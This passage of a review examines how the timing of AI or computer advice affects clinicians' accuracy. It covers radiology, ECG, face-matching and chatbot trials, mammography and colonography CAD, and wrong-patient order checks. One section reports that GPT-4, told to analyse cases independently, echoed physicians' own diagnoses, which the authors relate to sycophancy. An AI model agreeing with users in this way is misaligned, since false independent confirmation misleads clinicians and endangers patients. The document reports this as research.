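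In the first round, the radiologists were 63% accurate alone and 66% accurate after seeing the advice of the AI, which was itself 69% accurate. They disagreed with the AI in 181 of 600 readings and switched to its verdict in 37 of them, or 20%. They switched in 27% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 11% of those where it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. But they switched too rarely to benefit much. They were right in 93 of the 181 disagreements after seeing the advice, and would have been right in 109 if they had always switched.

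The third experiment, reported in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), asked 86 laypeople in Germany to judge whether the two photographs in each pair showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. For some pairs, people saw its verdict from the start. For others, they answered first, and if the AI disagreed, they saw its verdict and answered again.

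The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's in each experiment. Every match counts as following the AI, even if the person would have given the same answer alone. The figures for dog X-rays cover only the findings experts were most likely to agree on, because the correct answers for those findings are the most reliable.

| Task | When the AI's answer appeared | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
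|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog X-rays | From the start | 96% | 38% | 2.06 |
| Dog X-rays | After a first answer | 94% | 34% | 1.97 |
| Prostate MRI | From the start | 82% | 68% | 0.43 |
| Prostate MRI | After a first answer | 80% | 65% | 0.45 |
| Face matching | From the start | 94% | 28% | 2.13 |
| Face matching | After a first answer, if it differed | 96% | 38% | 2.03 |

Answering first did not clearly change how well people told right advice from wrong in any of the three studies. The veterinary and prostate radiologists relied on the AI slightly less, following less of both its right and its wrong advice. For the veterinary radiologists, the net effect was probably negative. They gained four points when the AI was wrong and lost two when it was right, but the AI was right on about 94% of all findings. The net effect would have been positive only if the AI had been wrong more than a third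 of the time.

The prostate comparison is harder to interpret because before the second round the radiologists saw a summary of how accurate they and the AI had been, which might have encouraged them to follow the AI more. The second round also included some different patients. On the 50 patients who appeared in both rounds, accuracy was 66% when radiologists answered first and 65% when they saw the AI from the start.

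In the face-matching experiment, the final answers of people who answered first agreed with the AI more often than those of people who saw every verdict from the start, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Kokje and colleagues nonetheless conclude that delayed, selective advice reduces over-reliance but makes people reject more correct advice. Their conclusion is based on the pairs of faces for which people saw the AI's verdict. People who answered first rejected 41% of the correct verdicts they saw, compared with 6% among people who saw every verdict from the start. But people who answered first saw a correct verdict only when their own answer was wrong, so these were the pairs they found hardest. Across all the pairs that the AI got right, they gave the wrong final answer less often than the other group (4% against 6%).

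The comparison of over-reliance has a similar problem. People who answered first accepted a wrong verdict in 0.9% of all their decisions, compared with 2.1% for people who saw the verdict from the start. In another 1.9% of decisions, however, those who answered first made the same mistake as the AI on their own. The software then showed nothing, so the mistake stood. Some of the 2.1% must also be shared mistakes, so the fair comparison is between 2.8% (0.9% plus 1.9%) and 2.1%. A clinician who misses a tumour that the AI has also missed would get no warning from such a system, and might even take the lack of one as confirmation.

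The AI was wrong about only nine pairs of faces, so these results could depend on the particular photographs. Overall accuracy was about 93% when people answered first and 92% when they saw the AI's verdict from the start, a difference that could be due to chance.

Kokje and colleagues also let users choose what the AI showed them. In one experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's verdict and did so for 27% of the face pairs. They followed it more when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. In another, 77 people always saw the verdict and could ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. They asked for it for 13% of pairs and were then less likely to follow the verdict. People probably ask for a verdict when they are unsure of themselves and for a score when they doubt the verdict. Neither option improved overall accuracy.

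### Conflicting results from doctors

Two studies of doctors found clear effects of the order, but in opposite directions.

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) found that doctors were more accurate when they saw the AI's diagnosis first than when they answered before seeing it. In one experiment, 12 Italian radiologists assessed 240 knee MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They answered first on half of the scans and saw the AI's diagnosis from the start on the rest. Half of the scans in each set also came with a heatmap. In the other experiment, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Of these doctors, 21 answered first and 23 saw the AI's diagnosis first.

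| Task and readers | Unaided | Answered first | Saw AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI, less experienced | 77% | 84% | 81% |
| Knee MRI, more experienced | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| Knee MRI with heatmap, less experienced | 77% | 73% | 83% |
| Knee MRI with heatmap, more experienced | 81% | 80% | 86% |
| ECG, residents | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| ECG, specialists | 66% | 68% | 82% |

The knee results are weaker evidence against judgement-first displays than they seem. Without heatmaps, answering first was at least as good as seeing the AI first. The whole disadvantage of answering first came from the scans with heatmaps, where radiologists who had answered first did slightly worse than they had unaided. Cabitza and colleagues found that the heatmaps made these radiologists more likely to trust the AI, whether it was right or wrong. It isn't clear why heatmaps would do harm only after a first answer.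 The overall effect of order was statistically significant, but with 12 radiologists, none of the differences between individual designs was.

The ECG results are harder to dismiss. The AI was right in 70% of cases, and the doctors who saw its diagnosis first were right in 82% or 83%. Even if they followed every correct diagnosis, they must have corrected at least 40% of the wrong ones. So they could tell right advice from wrong quite well without recording a judgement first. Specialists who answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis gained only two percentage points over their unaided accuracy.

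However, these were two different groups of doctors, and the group that saw the AI's advice first never gave unaided answers. That group may have had better ECG readers, though Cabitza and colleagues assigned doctors at random and balanced the groups for expertise. The AI's first five diagnoses were also all correct, which may have encouraged the doctors to trust it early on.

Cabitza and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. The first is that doctors who answer before seeing the AI's advice may stick to their answer when the AI disagrees and stop thinking when it agrees. The second is that doctors who see the AI's diagnosis first may treat it as a gut feeling that isn't their own, and find it easier to question. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with Taib and colleagues' study, in which breast-screening readers saw the AI's marks from the start and missed many more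 of the cancers it had not marked.

In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues had physicians diagnose patients while thinking aloud. Those who received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis did best, followed by those who received it with the clinical information, and then those who had no AI. The physicians who answered first were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They benefited more from good advice that contradicted them, even though anchoring on a first answer should have done the most harm in those cases.

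According to Yin and colleagues, this is because the physicians who answered first studied the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. Thinking aloud may also have helped, since someone who has just explained a diagnosis has reasons to compare with the AI's. All the physicians had to think aloud, so this can't by itself explain the difference between the groups, but it might have made answering first more helpful in the experiment than it would be on a ward where physicians don't think aloud.

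An earlier think-aloud study, *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), supports the idea that comparing one's own judgement with the AI's advice matters more than which comes first. In it, 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians received both correct and incorrect AI advice. Their wrong diagnoses often resulted from a failure to monitor their own reasoning while they assessed the advice. Recording a first judgement gives physicians something to monitor, but they still have to go back and ask why the AI disagrees. The radiologists in Fogliato's study often spent very little time on the AI's estimates after giving their own answers.

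The type of advice might explain some of the conflict. The veterinary radiologists saw only flags and percentages, the people matching faces saw only a verdict, and the prostate radiologists saw a verdict and an outline. None of them received reasons they could test against their own. If a first judgement improves discrimination only when the AI gives reasons, Yin's physicians should benefit and the others should not. But Cabitza's ECG readers also received written explanations after the AI's diagnosis, and those who had answered first improved by no more than four points. The researchers had deliberately made 40% of these explanations wrong or not fully relevant, so the study wasn't a fair test of good explanations.

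A better test would randomly assign doctors to see the advice before or after answering, with or without a written reason, and would include enough wrong advice to estimate d′ for each group. Until someone runs one, it is safer to predict that holding back advice lowers reliance than that it improves discrimination. Yin's result, which comes from physicians, is the best evidence for better discrimination, but the three experiments above show no sign of it and the ECG experiment suggests worse discrimination.

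### When the AI sees the clinician's answer

A doctor who consults a chatbot may type a suspected diagnosis into the same message as the case. This problem doesn't arise with software that reads X-rays, because it never receives the radiologist's opinion.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared giving physicians AI advice before and after they recorded their own answers. The 70 participants were American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 that had been instructed to collaborate with them. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot. The AI gave its own analysis,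 followed by a summary of where it matched theirs and where it differed, and they could then revise their answers.

Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 85%, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82%. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point gap between the physician groups could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, physicians who saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

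The physicians who answered first had scored 75% before they saw the AI, so their revisions improved their answers. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They were much more willing to change their answers than Fogliato's radiologists, perhaps because the chatbot gave reasons and commented on each of the physician's diagnoses. Some of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt.

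The team had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 29 cases from physicians who answered first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the team checked the same diagnoses against lists the AI had produced for the other group, without seeing any physician's answers, only 3% included all three. The sample covered just two of the six cases, but the difference is too large to be a coincidence. The AI's recommended next steps showed the same pattern, overlapping completely with the physician's in 52% of cases, compared with 24% for the other group's lists.

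This undermines the purpose of a judgement-first display. A doctor who wrongly suspects gout and then finds it on the AI's list will naturally take that as confirmation, but the AI may have listed it only because the doctor did. Everett and colleagues relate this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. The trial doesn't show whether this made the AI's advice less accurate, though such an effect might help explain why the physicians who answered first did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps.

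A fairly simple fix is for the software to send the case to the AI as soon as the doctor opens it, store the analysis, and reveal it once the doctor has answered. The AI then never sees the doctor's opinion, which is more reliable than instructing it to ignore that opinion.

The trial can't settle whether answering first helps physicians tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, because the researchers did not plant any wrong advice or report how often physicians followed the AI's actual mistakes. Besides the order, the two groups also differed in how they received the summary of agreements and disagreements, which appeared automatically for physicians who answered first and was optional for the others.

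### Time, confidence and second opinions

Studies differ on how much time clinicians lose by answering before they see the AI's advice. Fogliato's two groups both averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, although individual radiologists varied so much that the study could easily have missed a difference of half a minute. On the prostate scans that appeared in both rounds, the median time was 145 seconds when radiologists answered first and 116 seconds when they saw the AI from the start. Some of that difference may have come from practice or from having seen the patients before. Everett's physicians took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they didn't, which was not a significant difference. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the team excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

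Clinicians may dislike the design even when it doesn't slow them down. Fogliato's radiologists rated how much the AI had sped up their work at 2.5 out of 7 when they answered first and 4.2 when they saw its advice from the start. They called the AI useful for 17% of images in the first case and 36% in the second, though this difference could be due to chance. Their lower ratings are understandable, because advice that arrives after they have done the work can only confirm their answer or create more work. Everett's physicians were much happier, and nearly all of them in both groups said the AI had made them more confident in their diagnoses.

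Answering first may also make clinicians less likely to seek a second opinion when they disagree with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues asked the radiologists when they would want a colleague's opinion. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion in 11% of cases if they had seen the AI's advice from the start and in 6% if they had answered first. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. These estimates are imprecise, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. But disagreeing with an AI that is right 94% of the time is a good reason to ask a colleague, and a display that makes radiologists less likely to ask reduces the AI's value. A hospital could instead require a second opinion when the radiologist and the AI disagree about something serious.

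The first judgement may be more valuable where several clinicians assess the same patient, because a vote works best when the voters make different mistakes. Fogliato's radiologists agreed with one another more when they saw the AI from the start, which makes them more consistent but also more likely to share its mistakes. In the first round of the prostate study, when the radiologists answered first, a majority vote of all eight was right for 73% of patients, four points better than the AI. In the second round, when they saw the AI from the start, the vote was right for 75%, one point worse than the AI. Some patients differed between the rounds, and on those who appeared in both, the accuracy of the two votes differed by only two points.

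Recorded first judgements also let a hospital check how well its clinicians perform without AI. Despite their own results, Cabitza and colleagues recommend having doctors answer first when a hospital introduces an AI, and again at regular intervals, to find out whether the doctors are losing their skills or deferring too much to the AI. A hospital could ask for a first judgement on only a random sample of cases.

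## Computer-aided detection as a second reader in medical imaging

Routine breast screening used delayed computer advice long before the experiments on displays that withhold advice until the clinician has made a judgement. In the late 1990s, American radiologists began using computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. Its makers intended radiologists to read each scan unaided before looking at the marks, a practice called second reading.

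### An order that depended on the label

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such product, the ImageChecker M1000, in June 1998. The approval statement in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database describes software that draws the radiologist's attention to parts of the mammogram "after the initial reading has been completed". The FDA used the same wording for a rival product, the MammoReader, in 2002. It also described a version of the ImageChecker for chest CT scans as being used after the radiologist's own review.

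The ImageChecker's approval statement doesn't mention a lock to keep the marks hidden until the radiologist had finished. The MammoReader's safety summary, which the consultancy Innolitics republished in *SECOND LOOK*, describes an X-ray film scanner, a computer, and a screen that showed small copies of the films with crosshairs over possible tumours. Nothing in that description would have stopped a hurried radiologist from looking at the screen first. Current US rules, which Innolitics also reproduces, still handle the reading order by requiring the maker to describe the intended protocol in the labelling and train users in it.

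If a radiologist follows the order and keeps everything found on the first reading, the marks can only add findings, so they cannot lower sensitivity or raise specificity. Second reading should also prevent the kind of omission error that visible marks may have caused in Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking study, but it does not protect against false marks.

The early software produced many false marks. In tests, MammoReader marked 89% of 465 cancers, but it also put an average of 3.3 false marks on each healthy woman's mammogram. If five women in every 1,000 screened have cancer, that is more than 400 false marks for each mark on a cancer. When ten radiologists tested the software, they recalled 15.1% of women without it and 18.1% with it.

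### Second reading against concurrent reading

The best comparisons of the two orders come from CT colonography, a scan of the bowel for polyps, which can turn into cancer. In *Incremental benefit of computer-aided detection when used as a second and concurrent reader of CT colonographic data*, Halligan and colleagues (2011) had 16 experienced radiologists read scans of 112 patients, half of whom had polyps. Each radiologist read every scan three times, at least a month apart: once unaided, once with the marks held back at first, and once with the marks visible from the start. The team randomised the order of the three sessions.

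Second reading raised sensitivity by 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.8) and concurrent reading raised it by 4.5 (0.8 to 8.2). Specificity fell by about the same amount with both methods. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) for Interpretation* gives a similar estimate for second reading. Experienced radiologists would find polyps in six or seven more of every 100 people who have them and wrongly flag two more of every 100 who don't.

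Halligan's team concluded that concurrent reading is less effective, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The 2.5-point difference is one or two of the 56 patients with polyps, and the two confidence intervals overlap heavily. For polyps of at least 6 mm, the gain was statistically significant with second reading but not with concurrent reading, which doesn't establish that the two gains differ. The software was also weak by modern standards. According to AuntMinnie's *Second-reader CAD improves VC sensitivity*, it detected polyps in only 71% of the patients who had them and averaged 13.6 false marks per patient.

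Two smaller studies compared reading times. Taylor, Charman and colleagues, in *CT colonography* (2008), had ten radiologists read 25 scans using both concurrent and second reading, six weeks apart. Concurrent reading was 2.9 minutes faster per scan. Radiologists may have missed a few more polyps with it, mainly small ones, though that difference could be due to chance. Mang, Bogoni and colleagues (2014), in a study also called *CT colonography*, tested seven less experienced radiologists on 70 scans and again found concurrent reading significantly faster. Second reading lowered their specificity by 3.6 points. All seven did the concurrent reading last, so practice may have helped them.

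The results for chest CT are similar, though the studies are weaker. Diagnostic Imaging's *Lung computer aided detection makes further improvements* reports that two German radiologists each found five percentage points more lung nodules (small growths that may be cancerous) with second reading than with concurrent reading, but took longer. AuntMinnie's *Lung CAD performs best as second reader* reports that researchers in Verona also found second reading more sensitive and significantly slower.

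| Scans and readers | Measure | Second reading | Concurrent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel, 16 radiologists | Sensitivity, compared with unaided | +7.0 points | +4.5 points |
| Bowel, 16 radiologists | Specificity, compared with unaided | −2.5 points | −2.2 points |
| Bowel, 10 radiologists | Odds of finding a polyp of 6 mm or more, compared with unaided | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| Bowel, 10 radiologists | Reading time | 2.9 minutes longer than concurrent | – |
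| Bowel, 7 radiologists | AUC (unaided: 0.78) | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Chest, 2 radiologists | Sensitivity | 57% and 74% | 52% and 69% |
| Chest, pooled studies | Reading time, compared with unaided | +78 seconds | −11 seconds |

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance in CT-Based Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reports the pooled times, neither of which is statistically significant. The concurrent figure is based on two studies, and its confidence interval runs from about eight minutes faster to eight minutes slower, which is too wide to show whether the software saves time. Four of the five studies that counted false positives found more of them with software, by between 0.05 and 1.86 per scan, but the review does not compare false positives between the two reading orders.

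The review's results for concurrent and second reading are hard to compare because the studies differed in their software and in how well radiologists performed unaided. With computer assistance, radiologists found 80% to 84% of nodules in the concurrent studies and 38% to 86% in the second-reading studies. But the concurrent studies used newer software, and their radiologists found 64% to 72% of nodules unaided, compared with only 21% in one of the second-reading studies.

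Radiologists probably find slightly more disease with second reading than with concurrent reading, but it's less clear that they get better at telling disease from healthy tissue. AUC, which measures this ability, was marginally higher with concurrent reading in both studies that reported it (0.88 against 0.86 in Taylor's). Radiologists who read twice may simply report more findings, both correct and incorrect. Halligan's specificity results are evidence against this, since radiologists using second reading found more patients with polyps without flagging noticeably more healthy patients.

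The benefit of second reading may also come mostly from looking twice, rather than from hiding the marks at first. A radiologist who reads a scan and then returns to it after seeing the marks looks at parts of it twice, and might have found another polyp on the second look without any software. None of the three colonography studies included a group that read each scan twice unaided, so they can't show how much the second look contributes.

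Most reader studies in mammography compared reading with software to reading without it. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that screening had passed as normal, including 31 from women who were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. The radiologists caught 42.1% of the cancers with the software and 32.2% without it, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women with it and 16.9% without it. All 19 recalled more healthy women when they used the software. It had marked 82% of the healthy women's mammograms, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer.

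### The field studies of mammography software

The software spread quickly in the United States after Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began paying for it. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. But Fenton and colleagues' 2007 study of community clinics, covering 1998 to 2002, had already found that radiologists were less accurate overall with the software than without it. A 2011 study found that it led to more false alarms without raising sensitivity or catching invasive tumours at an earlier stage. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy when radiologists used it with digital mammography.

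Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) acknowledged the dispute in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* but predicted that such software would become increasingly important once designers dealt with its weaknesses.

The field studies compared mammograms read with the software and mammograms read without it, so they can't isolate the effect of when radiologists looked at the marks or show that second reading failed. A radiologist who looked at the marks first would still have counted as a user of the software. The false marks are a more likely explanation for the software's record, and holding the marks back until the end would not make them more accurate. Someone who has to dismiss hundreds of false marks for every real cancer may start to dismiss all marks, or may take too many seriously and recall healthy women.

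### AI during the reading and a check afterwards

Newer AI tools often show their output while the radiologist is reading, and some screening programmes add a check afterwards. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, studied one such combination at 109 American sites. The AI draws boxes around suspicious areas and puts each mammogram in one of four categories of suspicion, and the radiologist sees both during the reading. If the radiologist does not recall the woman but the AI's score is above a set threshold, the system sends the mammogram to a breast imaging specialist. A specialist who agrees with the AI discusses the case with the first radiologist, who makes the final decision.

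The study compared 370,692 mammograms from before the change with 208,891 from after it. Radiologists in both periods also had the older, non-AI ImageChecker software.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 4.59 | 5.58 |
| Women recalled | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| Mammograms sent for the extra check | – | 8.0% |

For every 1,000 women, the new system found about one more cancer and recalled about six more women. Before the change, it took 23 recalls to find one cancer, so the extra recalls found cancer more often than earlier ones had. But Louis and colleagues could not separate the effect of the boxes from that of the later check. They cite an earlier reader study in which the boxes and categories alone raised sensitivity from 80.8% to 89.6%, so the check may have contributed only part of the gain. Because the study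 compared one period with a later one, other changes over time could also have affected the results. Most of the team work for DeepHealth, which makes the AI, and the rest consult for it.

In July 2026, Radiology published a second analysis, by McCabe and colleagues, of more than 577,000 mammograms. It draws on the same rollout as the first (Axente, 2026, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*, DeepHealth), so it does not independently confirm the earlier results. The new analysis separates the 60 general radiologists from the 35 breast specialists. The general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 women, and their recall rate from 9.06% to 10.40%. The specialists' detection rate did not change significantly.

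*Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that an accompanying editorial questioned whether the extra check was efficient. McCabe's team also acknowledged that radiologists' knowledge of the check may have affected how many women they recalled. Some radiologists might be less careful because they expect a specialist to catch their mistakes, while others might recall more women to avoid being corrected by a colleague.

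*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer* (Ng et al., 2023) shows more clearly what a later check can do alone. This European study added an AI check to a programme in which two radiologists already read every mammogram. Another human reading of the 7% to 11% of cases that the AI flagged found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and led to 1.6 to 3.0 more recalls per 1,000. Because the check came after the ordinary double reading, the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers, most of which were invasive.

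Other programmes use AI to replace some human readings. In the Swedish study that Diagnostic Imaging (2023) describes, AI replaced one of two independent readers. For 100,000 women, this would save 100,000 human readings and add 1,562 discussions to settle disagreements. In Danish centres, AI selected the mammograms that needed only one reader and marked suspicious areas on the rest. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These results are much better than the old software's, even though radiologists saw the marks on the riskier cases. The quality of the AI and the choice of cases for a second reader may therefore matter more than when the marks appear.

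### What the extra reading time bought

The colonography results allow a rough estimate of how much more radiologist time second reading takes, compared with concurrent reading, to find one more person with polyps. Suppose 1,000 people are scanned and 100 have polyps. If second reading is 2.5 percentage points more sensitive, as in Halligan's study, it finds two or three more of those 100 people. At Taylor's 2.9 extra minutes per scan, it also takes 48 more hours, or about 19 hours for each additional person found. The true difference in sensitivity could be zero, and some of the extra polyps would be too small to matter.

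A check after a finished reading adds less time because it is needed only where the AI and the radiologist disagree. Even if the check accounted for the whole American gain, it took about 80 extra readings to find each additional cancer, or about four hours at three minutes per reading. The European figures are of the same order. The comparison is loose, since it involves different diseases and different software. The check also can't find a cancer that both the radiologist and the AI missed, or spare a healthy woman whom the radiologist has already decided to recall.

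Singh and colleagues suggest that second reading also preserves radiologists' skills, particularly those of trainees, because they have to interpret each scan before seeing any marks. Sensitivity figures don't measure this possible benefit. A department could get much of it without a full second reading of every scan by hiding the AI's output until the radiologist has reached a conclusion, then showing it only if the two disagree.

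## Forced pauses in hospital ordering systems

Makers of mammography software relied mainly on labelling and training to get radiologists to read the scan first. Software for ordering drugs and tests can enforce a pause, because clinicians have to go through its ordering screen to place an order. Hospitals have tested such pauses on real patients' orders since at least 2006. This evidence predates current AI, and the software followed fixed rules, such as showing a box at the start of every session or blocking orders that combined two drugs that interact badly. In the largest studies, the software only prompted clinicians to check that they had the right patient, and gave no advice.

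### An identity check locked for 2.5 seconds

Doctors in an emergency department switch between patients all day and sometimes order a scan or a drug for the wrong one. In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) tested a safeguard against such errors in five emergency departments. According to The Hospitalist, the departments were at teaching hospitals in New York City and together had 250,000 visits a year. At the start of each ordering session, a box showed the patient's full name, date of birth and medical record number. The clinician had to confirm the patient's identity and could not close the box for 2.5 seconds.

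Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%. The rate was 2.0 per 1,000 orders before the change and 1.4 after it, according to NEJM. Two years later, the rate was still 24.8% lower than at the start.

The study was not randomised, but Green and colleagues compared the departments with their own earlier record and with inpatients over the same period. The reduction appeared in both comparisons, so a hospital-wide change is unlikely to explain it. A change that affected only the emergency departments could still have contributed.

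Clinicians kept the box open for an average of 4.2 seconds. The times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.0 seconds, so a few long views may have pulled up the average while many clinicians closed the box almost as soon as they could. Those who reported having the wrong patient took 4.9 seconds, compared with 4.1 for the rest. The box added only about two minutes to a shift, but because errors were rare, preventing each one took 1.5 hours of physicians' time.

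*Just a few seconds of your time*, an editorial by Wears (2015) in the same issue, drew attention to how much time the pauses take in total. Its title continues "at least 130 million times a year", which is roughly the number of visits to American emergency departments. At 4.2 seconds per visit, the box would take up about 150,000 hours a year nationally, and more if visits involved several ordering sessions. A pause therefore shouldn't be judged by how short it feels. But the number of errors prevented would also grow in proportion to the number of visits, so the national total alone doesn't show that the check isn't worthwhile.

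### Errors that clinicians catch themselves

Clinicians seldom report the orders they place for the wrong patient. According to Columbia University, voluntary reports had suggested about nine such orders a year at the average hospital. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, developed the retract-and-reorder measure to find unreported ones. It counts cases where a clinician cancels an order within ten minutes of placing it and then, within the next ten minutes, places the same order for a different patient. Interviews with clinicians confirmed that 170 of 223 such cases (76%) were wrong-patient orders. By this measure, clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009.

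Green and colleagues used the same measure. About a quarter of the events it finds are not wrong-patient orders, and an identity check probably can't prevent those. If the same proportion applied in Green's departments, a 30% fall in events would mean real wrong-patient orders fell by nearly 40%.

More seriously, the measure misses errors that nobody notices. Suppose clinicians place 100 orders for the wrong patient, notice 60 within ten minutes and never notice the other 40. An identity check that caught 18 of the 60 and none of the 40 would reduce measured events by 30% without preventing any error that would have reached a patient.

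*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a similar check at a hospital in the Bronx. It argues that near misses have the same causes as the errors that reach patients, so preventing one should prevent the other. That is reasonable, but errors with the same cause may not be equally easy to notice, and a brief check probably catches the obvious ones first.

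Some evidence suggests that Green's box did more than the measure shows. The Bronx paper reports that Green's clinicians backed out of about five in every 1,000 sessions because they had selected the wrong patient. Measured events fell by 0.6 per 1,000 orders, which would be only three per 1,000 sessions even if every session had five orders. Clinicians therefore seem to have caught more mistakes at the box than the fall in measured events accounts for. Without the box, some of these additional mistakes might have reached a patient, though clinicians would probably have noticed many of them before placing an order.

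### Clicking once or typing the details

Green's box combined a delay with a display of the patient's details and a request to confirm them, so any of the three could have produced the effect. In their randomised trial of 901,776 ordering sessions by 4,028 clinicians, Adelman and colleagues compared two other checks. A single click to confirm the patient's identity reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%). Typing the patient's initials, gender and age reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%).

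In the Bronx, clinicians had to type the patient's initials and year of birth. If they got these wrong twice, the software blocked the order. Events in the emergency department fell from about six a week to four, but the test lasted only eight weeks and had no parallel control group.

| Check | Study | Time per session | Fall in retract-and-reorder events |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click | Adelman and colleagues, randomised | – | 16% |
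| Box locked for 2.5 seconds | Green and colleagues, before and after | 4.2 seconds | 30% |
| Typed initials and birth year | *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, before and after | 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 with practice | 35% |
| Typed initials, gender and age | Adelman and colleagues, randomised | 6.6 seconds | 40% |

The trial can't show whether typing prevented more errors than clicking because it took longer or because it demanded more of the clinician. Green's box was the closest of the four to a pure delay, and events fell by almost twice as much as with Adelman's click, but the two studies took place in different hospitals and measured the effect differently. Comparing typed details with a box locked for 6.6 seconds would be a better test.

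Clinicians in the Bronx said they sometimes realised they had the wrong patient before typing anything, so the typing itself may not be essential. Perhaps knowing they would have to type the details made them read the name properly. If so, a delay would work only if clinicians spent it reading.

Typing the patient's initials may also catch a mistake that reading does not. A clinician who has the wrong record open will get an error message if they type the initials of the patient they have in mind, but not if they copy the initials from the screen.

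### Photographs and clearer names

Hospitals have also reduced wrong-patient orders without making anyone wait. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (*Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, 2020) studied a Boston emergency department that began a campaign to photograph patients at registration. The photograph appeared at the top of the patient's record.

Across about 2.6 million orders, there were 133 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders when the record had a photograph and 186 when it did not. Adjusted for differences between patients, clinicians and shifts, the odds were 43% lower with a photograph. Adelman's trial found about the same reduction with typed details, but the photographs took clinicians no extra time. The cameras and accessories cost less than $1,600.

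Photographs were not assigned at random, and the sickest patients were less likely to have one. That difference probably doesn't explain the result, since clinicians made fewer wrong-patient orders for the sickest patients. The monthly trend is harder to reconcile with such a large effect. During the campaign, the share of orders with a photograph rose by 2.16 percentage points a month. If photographs prevented 53 events per 100,000 orders, the overall rate should have fallen by about 1.1 per 100,000 each month, but the reported fall was only 0.19. Photographs may therefore prevent fewer errors than the main comparison suggests, unless one of the published figures is wrong.

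Other evidence still favours patient photographs. In *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) cite a second large study with a similar result, and a simulation in which people noticed sooner that they had the wrong patient when records included photographs. The American guide to safe electronic records that they helped revise now strongly recommends displaying photographs.

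Changing how newborns' names appear can help too. Columbia University describes a before-and-after study in a 50-bed neonatal intensive care unit that had listed babies under names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". The unit added the mother's first name, so these became "Wendysgirl Jackson" and "Brendagirl Johnson", and the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%.

If photographs and names work even roughly this well, hospitals can prevent wrong-patient orders without adding extra time. The clinician needs to notice whose record is open, and a forced pause is one way to make that more likely.

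### A drug alert that delayed treatment

Pauses that challenge a clinician's treatment decision carry a different risk. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a nearly absolute hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals, which Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues published in 2010. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed.

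The trial assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all residents, to the alert or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered both drugs. The alert blocked the order and labeled the combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need." Clinicians usually had to call the pharmacy to get past it. They could also enter that the antibiotic was to prevent a type of pneumonia, but they did so only seven times.

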